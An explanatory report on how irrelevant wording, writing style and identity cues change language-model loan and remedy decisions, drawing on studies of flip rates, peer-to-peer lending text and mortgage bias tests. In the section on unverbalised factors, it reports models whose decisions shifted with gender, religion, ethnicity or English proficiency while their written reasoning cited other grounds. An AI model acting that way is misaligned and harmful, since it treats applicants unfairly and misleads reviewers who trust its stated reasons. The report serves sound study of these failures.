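# Irrelevant wording in credit applications and its effect on language model decisions

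## How do language models enter credit decisions, and what is a spurious cue?

Credit underwriting is how a lender decides whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. The decision rests mainly on numbers such as income, debts and past repayment. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can also process accompanying text such as a cover letter, the description on a bank transfer, or a loan officer's comments. Lenders have begun to use these models for parts of underwriting, which creates a new kind of error in which wording unrelated to repayment affects who gets a loan.

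### The application file and the threshold

A US mortgage file centres on a standard application form and the applicant's bank statements. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on mortgage paperwork, describes how underwriters compare the two and check both against the guidelines of bodies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many US mortgages from lenders. Transaction descriptions follow no standard format, so even adding up an applicant's unsecured loans takes some interpretation. A company's file contains more prose. At Erste Bank in Austria, it includes financial statements, the purpose of the loan, details of collateral, risk assessments and the account manager's comments, and the lending policy that applies to it has 90 numbered paragraphs (Voboril, 2026, *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*).

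Consumer lenders rely heavily on three figures. A credit score summarizes a person's borrowing history as one number, usually between 300 and 850 in the United States. The debt-to-income ratio divides monthly debt payments by gross monthly income, so someone who earns $50,000 a year and pays $500 a month on existing debts has a ratio of 12%. The third figure, used for mortgages, is the loan-to-value ratio, which divides the loan by the value of the house. Borrowing $240,000 against a $300,000 house gives a ratio of 80%. The higher the ratio, the less the lender can count on getting its money back by selling the house.

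The lender uses figures like these to estimate the probability of repayment, p, and approves applications when p is above some threshold. In the simplest case, a lender that gains G on a repaid loan and loses L on a default should lend when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means p is above L/(G + L). With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $5,000, the threshold is about 83%. Real thresholds also depend on regulation and the lender's policy.

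A lender using a threshold can refuse someone who would have repaid or accept someone who defaults. Raising the threshold reduces bad loans but increases wrongful refusals. Wrongful refusals are much harder to see, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. For example, the public records of LendingClub, a US online lending platform, cover about 396,000 loans from 2007 to 2016. Borrowers repaid roughly 80% of them, but the records include outcomes only for loans that LendingClub made.

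### Four roles for a language model

The most direct design gives the model the applicant's file and asks for a recommendation. Researchers use it often because it is easy to set up. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) assigns the model the role of a bank's credit evaluator and describes an applicant for a $10,000 unsecured loan over 36 months. The applicant has an income of $50,000, $500 in monthly debt payments, a credit score of 680, no late payments in five years and $5,000 in savings. The model returns a score from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). A stray phrase can affect the outcome most directly in this role because the same program processes the phrase and produces the score.

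Given only the standard figures, language models generally predict repayment less well than conventional models. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave 21 features of LendingClub loans to three small open language models and to LightGBM, a conventional program that combines many decision trees. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one, so random guessing scores 0.5. LightGBM was trained on 80% of the loans and scored 0.73 on the rest. The language models, which had no training on the task, scored 0.67, 0.65 and 0.61. Combining the best of them with LightGBM gave 0.70, which is lower than LightGBM alone. The language models dated from 2024, had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may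 be out of date. There is more support for the finding that language models do worse. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in their own name, cite several studies with the same result and note that language models are not standard as standalone credit risk models.

AlMarri and colleagues also removed free text such as job titles, which a language model might be able to use if applicants' wording carries information about default. That possibility motivates the second role, in which the lender keeps its conventional score and uses the language model to turn text into inputs for it. For example, the model might convert a business plan into a rating for management experience from 1 to 5. If a stray phrase lifts that rating from 3 to 4, only the number is passed to the score, and nobody looking at the score can tell where the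 extra point came from. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that a language model's biases may pass through such hybrid systems into the credit decision.

An experiment on bank statements shows how a small piece of text can distort an intermediate fact. Toles and colleagues inserted an incoming transfer into a statement, varied the sender's name, and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of transfers from people with English names and 74.0% of transfers from people with non-English names. For Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names, the rate was 92.4% in their own scripts and 52.9% in Latin letters. Asking which deposits *could* be foreign encourages models to flag more of them. Still, a sender's name is weak evidence of where money came from, and a loan officer who sees the flag may well ask the applicant for more documents. Toles and colleagues tested an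 assistant that answers questions, and did not measure approvals.

The third role is drafting the credit memo, which sets out the case for a loan and its risks for the person or committee that decides. A stray phrase in the application can change what the memo emphasizes. The model may leave out a weakness, or describe the same cash flow as "solid" in one memo and "adequate" in another, and the human reader starts from that account.

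Voboril's prototype at Erste Bank does a related task, checking corporate files against lending policy, and leftover text may have caused one of its mistakes. On 11 real applications, the system, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, correctly marked 11 of 13 known policy exceptions, which are permitted departures from policy that the bank must document. In one of the two misses, the new loan lacked covenants, which are promises by the borrower such as keeping certain financial ratios, but the end of the file listed covenants from an earlier loan. The model could not determine which loan they belonged to and did not flag the missing covenants. The old list is a plausible explanation for this one miss, but it is untested because Voboril does not report running the file again without it.

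In the fourth role, the model acts as an agent that carries out a series of steps across several systems, such as sorting documents, extracting figures, calculating income and looking up policy. Each step uses the output of the one before. If an odd phrase in a letter leads the agent to file it as the wrong type of document, the income calculation may use the wrong page. The final summary would then contain a wrong figure, with no trace of the phrase that caused it.

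A tool can move from one role to another. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank that buys software to enter borrowers' financial statements into a standard template. The software starts flagging possible covenant breaches, then drafts parts of the memo, and eventually the bank's risk ratings change with its output. The bank never decided to use the software in credit decisions, updated its list of models, or tested the software for its new use. Such cases could make it hard to count how many lenders use language models to decide on credit, because a lender may not know that it does.

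### What lenders are known to use

The clearest public examples of deployed systems are agents and memo drafters. TD Bank Group, a Canadian bank, uses an agent on applications for mortgages and home equity credit. According to Banking Exchange's *TD Launches Agentic AI to Improve Real Estate Secured Lending*, the agent classifies the client's documents, extracts key information, calculates income, checks figures against selected policy requirements, looks for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for the underwriter. TD reports that this stage now takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes the agent more modestly, as gathering missing documents and verifying data.

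DBS, Singapore's largest bank, uses AI agents to draft credit memos for corporate loans. After a pilot with 150 employees, it began extending the system to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The agents draw on annual reports, industry research and internal records. Relationship managers can spend up to 40% of their time on memos and related work, and DBS wants to cut that time by at least 30%. The credit manager reviews the draft and makes the final decision, according to an interview with the bank's chief executive in The Business Times.

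These figures come from the two banks themselves and concern speed. TD also says its results are more accurate, but none of these accounts gives an error rate or mentions a test of whether irrelevant wording changes the output.

The best evidence on the scoring decision itself, however, comes from Europe and suggests little use of language models. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops between May and August 2025 with 13 banks, chosen from those that already used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Ten used AI for credit scoring, but none reported using generative AI, the category that includes language models, for that purpose. They cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons, and relied on established methods, mainly models built from decision trees. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) also records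 that humans make the credit decisions except on some small retail loans, though the banks differed on what human involvement means. At some banks, it meant only explaining a decision to a customer who asked.

The sample is small, and the information comes from the banks themselves and is more than a year old. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), the supervisors who summarised it in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalising to the whole sector. In a February 2026 speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026) of the ECB's Supervisory Board said that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision used AI in some form. He named IT operations, legal and document analysis, and customer-facing or staff support as the main areas for generative AI. Document analysis could include loan files, but he did not break that category down. The same month, Taipei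 Times (2026) reported that the ECB was running further workshops to find out how banks use generative AI.

Other systems in the literature are experiments. Erste Bank's policy checker is a prototype from an internship. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a tool designed to help human underwriters with small business loans. Its developers tested it on 8,400 short financial reports, and three experts judged 70 samples.

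Toles and colleagues write that mortgage firms have begun to put language model agents into their workflows, but they do not say how many firms or for which steps. US regulators evidently expect some credit decisions to be automated. The guide that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued to bank examiners in November 2026 places instant credit decisions in its highest risk tier, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). None of these sources gives the number of lenders that let a language model approve or deny loans, and less is known about smaller online lenders than about large banks.

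### Spurious cues, flips and noise

A spurious cue is text that changes a model's decision although it has no stable, legitimate bearing on the applicant's credit risk. Take this invented application:

> I am applying for $10,000 over 36 months to replace my van. I earn $50,000 a year, pay $500 a month on existing debts and have a credit score of 680.

A second version is identical except for one more sentence at the end:

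> My brother and I have supported the same football club since we were boys.

If the model approves one version and denies the other because of the football sentence, that sentence is a spurious cue. A different decision would be reasonable if the extra sentence were "My hours will be cut in half in March". The word "stable" in the definition excludes a pattern that holds in one set of past loans but not in the next. "Legitimate" excludes facts that a lender may not use even if they are predictive, such as the applicant's religion. Spurious cues of this sort get into a file by accident, so they are a separate problem from security attacks in which someone hides instructions in a document to steer the model.

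Giving a model both versions is a paired test, and a pair flips when the two decisions differ. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, write the flip rate as

FR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

where N is the number of pairs, f(xᵢ) is the decision on the original application i, f(xᵢ′) is the decision on the altered one, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The net effect is the approval rate with the cue minus the approval rate without it, in percentage points. The two can come apart, as these invented results for 1,000 pairs show.

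| What changes between the versions | Denied, then approved | Approved, then denied | Flip rate | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A added | 40 | 40 | 8% | 0 points |
| Cue B added | 10 | 70 | 8% | −6 points |
| Nothing (same text run twice) | 15 | 15 | 3% | 0 points |

Cue A changed the answer for 80 applicants, but a lender that looked only at approval rates would conclude that it is harmless. Cue B also changed 80 answers, and it lowered approvals overall.

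The last row of the table shows the noise floor, which is the flip rate when nothing meaningful changes. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. If a model approves an application with probability p on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 2% when p is 0.99. This noise raises the flip rate, but flips are equally likely in either direction, so their net effect averages out to zero over many pairs. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the noise floor.

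Basu and Chakraborty estimated their floor at about 5%, using 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. The pairs covered ten kinds of decision, including loan approval. The estimate mixes run-to-run randomness with sensitivity to trivial edits, and it cannot be right for every model. The three steadiest of the 11 models they tested changed their decisions on only 1.1% to 1.3% of pairs, even when the researchers swapped names, credentials or phrasing. A lender therefore needs to measure the floor for its own model and task.

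Some of a model's mistakes are systematic. In the mortgage test, Toles and colleagues made two sets of documents for each question-and-answer pair. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got the first set wrong, it got the second wrong 76% of the time, compared with 7% when it got the first right. Part of that difference arises because some questions are harder than others, but a lender can't remove an error that recurs like this by running the file several times and taking the majority answer.

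Whether a cue flips a decision depends heavily on how close the application was to the threshold. In their mortgage experiment, Tripathy and Buckmann restricted the model to two answers, A for approve and B for deny, and subtracted its raw score for B from its raw score for A. This margin measures how close the application was to the threshold, and a positive margin means approval. For example, a cue that lowers the margin by 0.5 would turn an approval with a margin of 0.3 into a denial but would not change an approval with a margin of 4. An application is borderline if it is close enough to the threshold for small changes to alter the decision. A test set full of very strong and very weak applicants will contain few borderline applications, so it can give a flip rate near zero for a cue that would change many decisions among applicants in the middle.

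## When does an applicant's wording say something real about credit risk?

A lender could object that a model is not always wrong to change its decision because of an applicant's wording. If borrowers who ask for God's blessing default more often than otherwise similar borrowers who don't, a model that rates them lower is using evidence of credit risk. Lenders have long relied on soft information, which comes from a borrower's words rather than standard figures such as income or credit score. Loan officers gather it in interviews. Peer-to-peer platforms, which match borrowers with individual lenders online, collected it through a text box, and researchers could use the platforms' records to check whether the words predicted repayment.

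### What loan descriptions predicted

Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019), in *When Words Sweat*, studied Prosper, a US platform where individuals bid to fund each other's loans. Borrowers posted 122,479 requests between April 2007 and October 2008. Lenders funded 19,446 of them, and roughly a third of the funded loans defaulted. The researchers first predicted default without the text of the requests, using credit grade, debt-to-income ratio, loan size, interest rate and other variables, including age, gender and race as judged from profile photographs. They then added each text's length, readability and spelling mistakes, and how often it used each of 1,052 common words and word pairs.

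On loans left out of the training, adding the text raised the model's ROC-AUC from 0.707 to 0.726, and the text alone scored 0.667. The text helped most for borrowers with the weakest credit grades, where the score rose from 0.626 to 0.656. The researchers estimated that a lender putting $1,000 into each of the 1,000 most promising loans would have earned $57,571 more by choosing them with the text than without it.

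Borrowers who defaulted were twice as likely as those who repaid to use the word "God" in their loan requests. Borrowers who repaid were 4.8 times as likely as defaulters to use "reinvest". Defaulters also wrote more about hardship and family, explained themselves more, and more often asked lenders for help.

Some of these words might only repeat what the credit grade already shows, so Netzer and colleagues also ran a regression that held the financial and demographic variables constant. Religious words still predicted default, but the effect of a single word was small. In a 200-word request, the coefficient implies that one more religious word lowers the chance of repayment from 67% to about 65%, which should matter only for borderline applications. The regression covered 64 categories of words, and 14 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about three, so the result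 for any one category needs some caution.

These results compare different people, whereas a paired test changes the text of one application. Adding "God bless you" to a letter doesn't change the applicant's ability to repay. But a lender who knows little about the applicant may learn something from the phrase, because people who write it may repay at different rates from those who don't. A flipped decision in a paired test therefore shows that the model responded to the phrase, but the lender still has to work out whether it should have.

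In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict default from borrowers' descriptions alone. They used 119,101 LendingClub loans with descriptions, half of which were 24 words or shorter. They then gave BERT's score to a conventional decision-tree program along with eight standard inputs, including income, credit score and loan purpose. Adding the score raised ROC-AUC from 0.6575 to 0.6644, a statistically significant but very small gain. BERT's score alone reached only 0.571.

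The five loan descriptions that BERT rated riskiest contained possible spurious cues. Several had spelling mistakes, one borrower asked for help with bills and medication, and one wrote that they believed in the Lord. Of these five, only the borrower who asked for help defaulted. One of the five that BERT rated safest also defaulted. Ten loans are too few to prove much, and scores this extreme were rare, but they show how a score that helps slightly on average can be wrong about the people it rates riskiest.

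A single description can also mix evidence with irrelevant style. The combined model correctly predicted that one borrower would default. The borrower wrote in broken English with a Spanish spelling, mentioned taking a mother's body to Nicaragua for burial, and said that a loan at 25.8% interest was three months overdue. The missed payments are relevant to credit risk, but the spelling and the country are proxies for national origin. BERT's score affected the prediction more than any other input, but it doesn't show which part of the text was responsible. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo warn that this opacity could hide biases related to gender or ethnicity.

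Other studies disagree about how much the text adds. Kriebel and Stitz, in *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text in Peer-to-Peer Lending Using Deep Learning*, also found that even short LendingClub texts improve predictions significantly. But Dorfleitner, Priberny and colleagues (2016), in *Description-text related soft information in peer-to-peer lending*, found that text features hardly predicted default on two European platforms. On the less restrictive platform, spelling errors, text length and positive emotional words did predict who got funded. Lenders there seem to have reacted to wording that hardly predicted repayment, and a language model can make the same mistake.

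### What happens when ChatGPT rewrites the application

The Prosper and LendingClub texts date from 2007 to 2014, when applicants mostly had to write their own. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a small OpenAI model rewrite Prosper requests from 2007 and 2008, prompting it to make the text clearer and the borrower sound trustworthy. One borrower had wanted to "get reed of these high intrest debts", and the rewritten version included the phrase "unwavering commitment to fiscal responsibility". On average, the rewrites were 18% longer and had 65% fewer spelling and grammatical errors per word.

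The researchers then showed 120 requests, each in its original and rewritten form, to US adults recruited online, who did not know which texts ChatGPT had rewritten. One group rated writing quality from 1 to 10 and scored the rewrites 2.3 points higher. The other group rated its willingness to lend, which averaged 4.5 for the originals and about 1.5 points more for the rewrites, although the borrowers' finances were the same. These readers had no money at stake and were not required to have investment experience, so professional lenders might respond less to the rewriting.

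To see how the rewriting affected the information in the text, Cong and colleagues trained a model to act as a lender and compared its performance before and after.

| Information used by the simulated lender | ROC-AUC | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard figures only | 0.741 | 14.4% |
| Figures and original text | 0.750 | 23.9% |
| Figures and rewritten text, lender trained on original text | 0.742 | 14.5% |
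| Figures and rewritten text, lender retrained on rewritten text | 0.750 | 20.6% |

For a lender that did not retrain its model, the text lost almost all its value, and the rate of wrongly approved loans rose from 6.8% to 15.1%. Retraining restored much of the return but lowered that rate only to 12.2%. Cong and colleagues attribute the recovery in returns to greater reliance on the standard figures, whose weight in the model rose from 84% to 88%. That explanation seems incomplete, because a lender with only those figures earned a return of 14.4%. Perhaps the rewritten text still carried some information. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the figures-only results came from different types of model.

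A cue loses its value when people who will default can produce it as easily as people who will repay. Suppose 60% of borrowers who repay write polished applications, compared with 30% of those who default. If 20% of all borrowers default, a polished application raises the estimated chance of repayment from 80% to 89%. Now suppose 90% of the people who wrote badly use ChatGPT to polish their applications. Polished applications then come from 96% of borrowers who repay and 93% of those who default, so a polished application raises the estimate only from 80% to 80.5%.

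The few badly written letters that remain might still help predict default, but bad writing could also start to reflect other things about the applicant. If older people or recent immigrants are less likely to use the tool, bad writing becomes a proxy for age or immigration status. A model trained on older loans would still treat it as a sign of default.

Netzer and colleagues considered whether borrowers would change their wording once they knew what lenders looked for. They thought most would not manage it, partly because people choose pronouns and verb tenses largely without thinking. That was a reasonable argument in 2019. A rewriting tool now changes pronouns and tenses with no effort from applicants, even if they have never heard of the research.

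Cong and colleagues simulated both the borrowers' use of ChatGPT and the lenders' response, but two other studies examined real job applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers would pay considerably more for workers with customized applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after an AI tool for writing cover letters was introduced, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%, and employers gave more attention to work histories. Hiring differs from lending, but in both cases the reader was using the text to judge something that the writer could now imitate with little effort.

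### Three tests of relevance

A lender can decide whether a phrase should count by asking three separate questions.

1. **Prediction:** Does the phrase predict default once the lender knows the standard figures? In symbols, P(default | figures, phrase) must differ from P(default | figures).
2. **Stability:** Does the link hold in later years, for different groups of applicants, and after they start using rewriting tools?
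3. **Permission:** May the lender use the phrase lawfully and fairly?

A phrase has to pass all three tests. Even then, its effect on the decision should be in proportion to how much it changes the chance of repayment. If a phrase changes that chance by two percentage points, a model is wrong to give it the same weight as a missed mortgage payment.

The prediction test is harder to run because no one can observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. In Cong and colleagues' Prosper data, 27% of funded borrowers listed as not employed defaulted, compared with 35% of all funded borrowers. Lenders funded only 157 of about 5,300 requests from applicants listed as not employed, and probably picked those with other strengths, so the lower default rate doesn't show that unemployment makes people safer borrowers. Cong and colleagues used a statistical correction for this kind of selection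 in their lender model.

**A stated job loss** usually passes all three tests. When someone writes "I was laid off last week", the income figure in their file may be out of date, so the sentence adds information. The link to default is stable because people repay loans out of income, and rewording the sentence doesn't change the fact that the applicant lost their job. Lenders are generally allowed to consider income and employment, and they can check this claim. If the income figure already reflects the job loss, the sentence adds little, and a model that marks the applicant down for both is counting the same problem twice.

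Spelling errors are weak predictors of repayment. With the financial variables held constant, Netzer and colleagues found no effect of spelling mistakes in one regression. In another, each mistake lowered the odds of repayment by about 1%. Cong and colleagues counted spelling and grammatical errors together and found 9.8 per 100 words among borrowers who defaulted, 9.3 among those who repaid, and 11.1 in requests that lenders turned down. Since lenders had already screened out many texts with errors, the first two figures may understate the link, but these results give little reason to penalize applicants for errors. Spelling is also an unstable signal, because applicants can use ChatGPT to remove errors in seconds. Penalizing errors can also be unfair to people who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. A misspelled employer's name might justify a question about the employer,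 but not a lower rating.

**Religious phrases** may help predict credit risk, but the evidence comes from one platform in one 18-month period, which is not enough to call the link stable. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2024), which used loan assessments written by people and by ChatGPT, found that the effect of important words depended heavily on context. "God bless" may be a habitual courtesy in one community and a sign of desperation in another. Lenders do not need to settle this question, because US law bars religious discrimination in lending.

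**A plea for help** is the hardest of the four. "Need help" was more common in Prosper requests that ended in default, and also in those that lenders refused to fund, so lenders seem to have treated it as a warning. It may signal financial trouble that the standard figures do not yet show. However, rewriting tools can remove it, and people differ in how readily they ask for help for reasons unrelated to money. No general rule forbids a lender from considering a plea, though penalizing someone for asking politely seems unfair. The reason for the plea is usually more useful. If an applicant writes "Please help me, my hospital bills have doubled," the lender can verify the claim about the bills and should take them into account while ignoring the words "please help me."

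### Who decides what is irrelevant

The lender has to decide which wording is irrelevant before testing the model, because it is too easy to find a reason for a flip after seeing it. Netzer and colleagues, for example, suggest that defaulters' polite language may be inauthentic, and cite research in which reminders of God made people take more risks. If religious borrowers had repaid more often, a sense of duty could have explained that equally well. Such explanations can be worth studying, but they are too flexible to show whether a model made a mistake.

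In practice, the lender should list in writing the facts that may affect a decision, how it will verify them, and the kinds of wording that must have no effect. The list should be specific. For example, "count documented medical debt and ignore how the applicant asks for help" makes clear how to treat the hospital bills, which "ignore tone" leaves open.

Whoever is accountable for the lender's credit policy, usually a credit risk committee, should decide disputed cases. The model's developers and the software vendor should not decide them, because they have an interest in the model passing. Analysts who did not build the model should supply the evidence on prediction and stability, and the compliance team should be able to veto a phrase on legal grounds. Some of this expertise is available outside the lender. Netzer and colleagues cite a 2018 US government report in which online lenders described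 hiring specialist law and consulting firms to check their models against fair lending rules.

If the evidence is missing or mixed, the phrase should count as irrelevant until someone shows otherwise. Leaving it out will often make little difference to predictions, given how little BERT's score added to the standard figures. Using it could lead to a wrongful refusal, and the applicant may never learn that a phrase caused it. However, text may help most when an applicant has little credit history, so ignoring it could shut out people who are also disadvantaged by the standard figures. A lender can avoid much of that harm by asking every applicant directly about recent changes in work, income and expenses, so that nobody's chances depend on having thought to mention them.

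## How do an applicant's style and identity cues change the decision?

Once a lender has listed the wording that must have no effect, it can test whether that wording changes decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven language models released in 2025. A typical application is a short first-person statement giving the applicant's name, age, job, city, income, credit score, debt-to-income ratio, loan amount and purpose. The model acts as a loan officer, reasons in writing, and then approves or rejects the application.

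For each cue, another language model wrote two versions of the application, one that strengthened the cue and one that weakened or reversed it. For example, one letter might be formal and the other casual. The net effect here is the approval rate for the version with the stronger cue minus the rate for the other version.

### Which cues moved loan approvals

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unverbalised factors, which influence a model's decision but are missing from the reasons it writes down. A cue qualified if it flipped the decision in significantly more pairs in one direction than in the other, and if the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped cases. Repeating a detail from the application did not count as citing it. The table lists the qualifying cues for loan decisions.

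| Version with more approvals | Model and net effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.8, QwQ-32B 2.2, Gemma 3 12B 2.1, Grok 4.1 Fast 2.1, GPT-4.1 1.7 |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B 4.8, Gemma 3 12B 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B 4.4, Gemma 3 12B 3.3 |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 6.0 |
| Minority race (a separate test) | Claude Sonnet 4 3.7, QwQ-32B 2.0 |
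| Minority-sounding name | QwQ-32B 2.2 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 3.7 |

Differently worded gender tests gave similar results, with women ahead by 2.7 points for Gemini and 1.5 points for GPT-4.1.

A model missing from a row may still have reacted to the cue, because the researchers excluded any cue that a model cited too often, in many cases before measuring its effect. They excluded religion for the six models other than Claude for this reason, so the table doesn't show that only Claude responded to religion. Grok often mentioned an applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant to underwriting, and the researchers' software tended to count such remarks as citations.

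Across 2,500 pairs of applications that differed by small edits, Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, only a sentence about religious affiliation differed, but Claude treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

Many more decisions changed than that figure suggests. The statistical test depends on how many pairs flipped in each direction, so those counts can be estimated from its result. It implies that about 14% of the pairs flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 in favour of the majority one. Some of those flips were noise, but each version got only one response, so we can't tell how many.

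Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases, the highest rate among the loan examples that the researchers describe in detail, and ethnicity in 1.7%. Gemma 3 27B cited formal tone in 2.4%, and the smaller Gemma cited English proficiency in 1.0%. Someone reading the written reasoning would therefore rarely see the cue and would usually find a financial argument instead.

In one case, a janitor reported an income of $156,564 and applied for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved him. Someone who saw only one of these responses might find it reasonable.

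The English test produced a similar contrast for a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who wanted $3,064 for legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B rejected her application when it was full of grammatical errors because her score was too low. It approved the flawless version, citing the small loan and her low debts.

These effects are small enough that some could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 7.3 points for the effect of formal tone on Gemma 3 27B, and −0.9 to 4.2 points for the effect of gender on GPT-4.1. These intervals are wider than necessary because the method used to calculate them treats the paired versions as unrelated samples. Repeating the whole procedure five times on Gemma 3 12B gives some reassurance. The researchers found a gender effect in all five runs, effects of English proficiency and formality in four, and an effect of minority ethnicity in two,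 and no cue reversed direction in any run.

A cue's effect and how often the model mentions it can both depend on the task. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their test of English proficiency with hiring decisions, proficient English raised the rate of interview offers by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. Formality had no significant effect on hiring. A model that cites an applicant's English when screening job candidates may still omit it from its reasoning about a loan.

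Training a model to reason at length did not clearly reduce the number of factors that affected its decisions without being mentioned in its reasoning. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ had the extra reasoning training. Each had three such factors on the loan task. Qwen favoured formal letters by 2.3 points. QwQ did not, but it favoured women.

### Small average gaps and unstable individual decisions

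*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) covers writing style more fully, but it uses US consumers' complaints about financial companies, not loan applications. The numbers below therefore cannot be read as approval rates. They are useful because Priest measured average gaps and individual instability separately on the same texts.

Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Three systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini and a system called Jev, then chose between no action, a non-monetary fix and a monetary remedy. Jev returns a probability for each option instead of written text.

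Older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, and the kind of place made no detectable difference. On 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back for the final test, the largest gap in the rate of monetary remedies was 0.47 percentage points, between the college-educated and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. Because that model awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, the high-school style was about 5% less likely to get it.

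Individual decisions were much less steady. Given two randomly chosen style versions of the same complaint, GPT-5-mini awards money to only one of them 6.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini does so 3.8% of the time, and Jev's rate lies between 2.6% and 3.3%, depending on the set of rewrites. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini awarded money to some of the 36 versions but not to others. The shifts went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

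Little of this instability came from the kind of person the style suggested. In Jev's outputs, effects of the writer's apparent background that were consistent across both rewriting models accounted for an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Almost half of the variation depended on which model did the rewriting. If loan decisions work the same way, an applicant's choice of writing tool could affect the decision more than whether the letter sounds educated, though neither is strong evidence of whether the applicant will repay.

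Randomness explains some of the rest. When Priest reran GPT-4o-mini on identical text, the model chose the same one of the three remedies 97.2% of the time, so the noise floor for any change of remedy is 2.8%. The floor for monetary decisions alone can be no higher, because some of the changes were between no action and a non-monetary fix.

As positive controls, Priest also changed the facts of the complaints. One edit added a documented bank error and a dollar loss, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary remedies differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two. Across the three systems, the response to the facts was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest average style gap. The models clearly responded to the content of the complaints, so general insensitivity does not explain the small style gaps. The comparison is less reassuring for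 an individual, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the average gap.

The rewrites sometimes changed the facts too. Priest had two other language models compare a sample of them with the originals. One flagged a material change in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%, and they rarely flagged the same ones. After Priest removed every flagged rewrite, GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions still disagreed 94% as often as before. Altered facts seem to explain only a small part of the instability, although changes that both models missed could explain more.

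In both experiments, polished writing helped the applicant when it had any effect. Neither experiment shows how large the effect would be for real applicants, because language models wrote the casual and error-filled versions, and real people may write less stereotypically. Priest did not test race, gender, dialect or writing in a second language.

### Stated and implied race in mortgage tests

Race is the most studied identity cue, and the results conflict. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, each turned into a list of fields that included income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and state. The researchers labelled each applicant as Black or white and assigned a credit score of 640, 715 or 790, which gave six versions of each application. The model had to reply with only an approval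 decision (1 or 0) and an interest rate.

A January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. Labeling an applicant "Black" reduced approvals about as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points.

The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest gap was 47 basis points. On a 30-year loan of $334,000, that rate difference adds about $35,700 in interest.

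These first results concern old models. Bowen and colleagues ran their main tests in April 2024 on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the oldest dating from 2023. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but only five clearly approved them less often. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of applications, which left almost no room for a gap in approvals. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than white applicants, but it gave one for only 74% of Black applicants, compared with nearly all white applicants. A lender using such a model would have to send a much larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants through another process, which could be slower or stricter.

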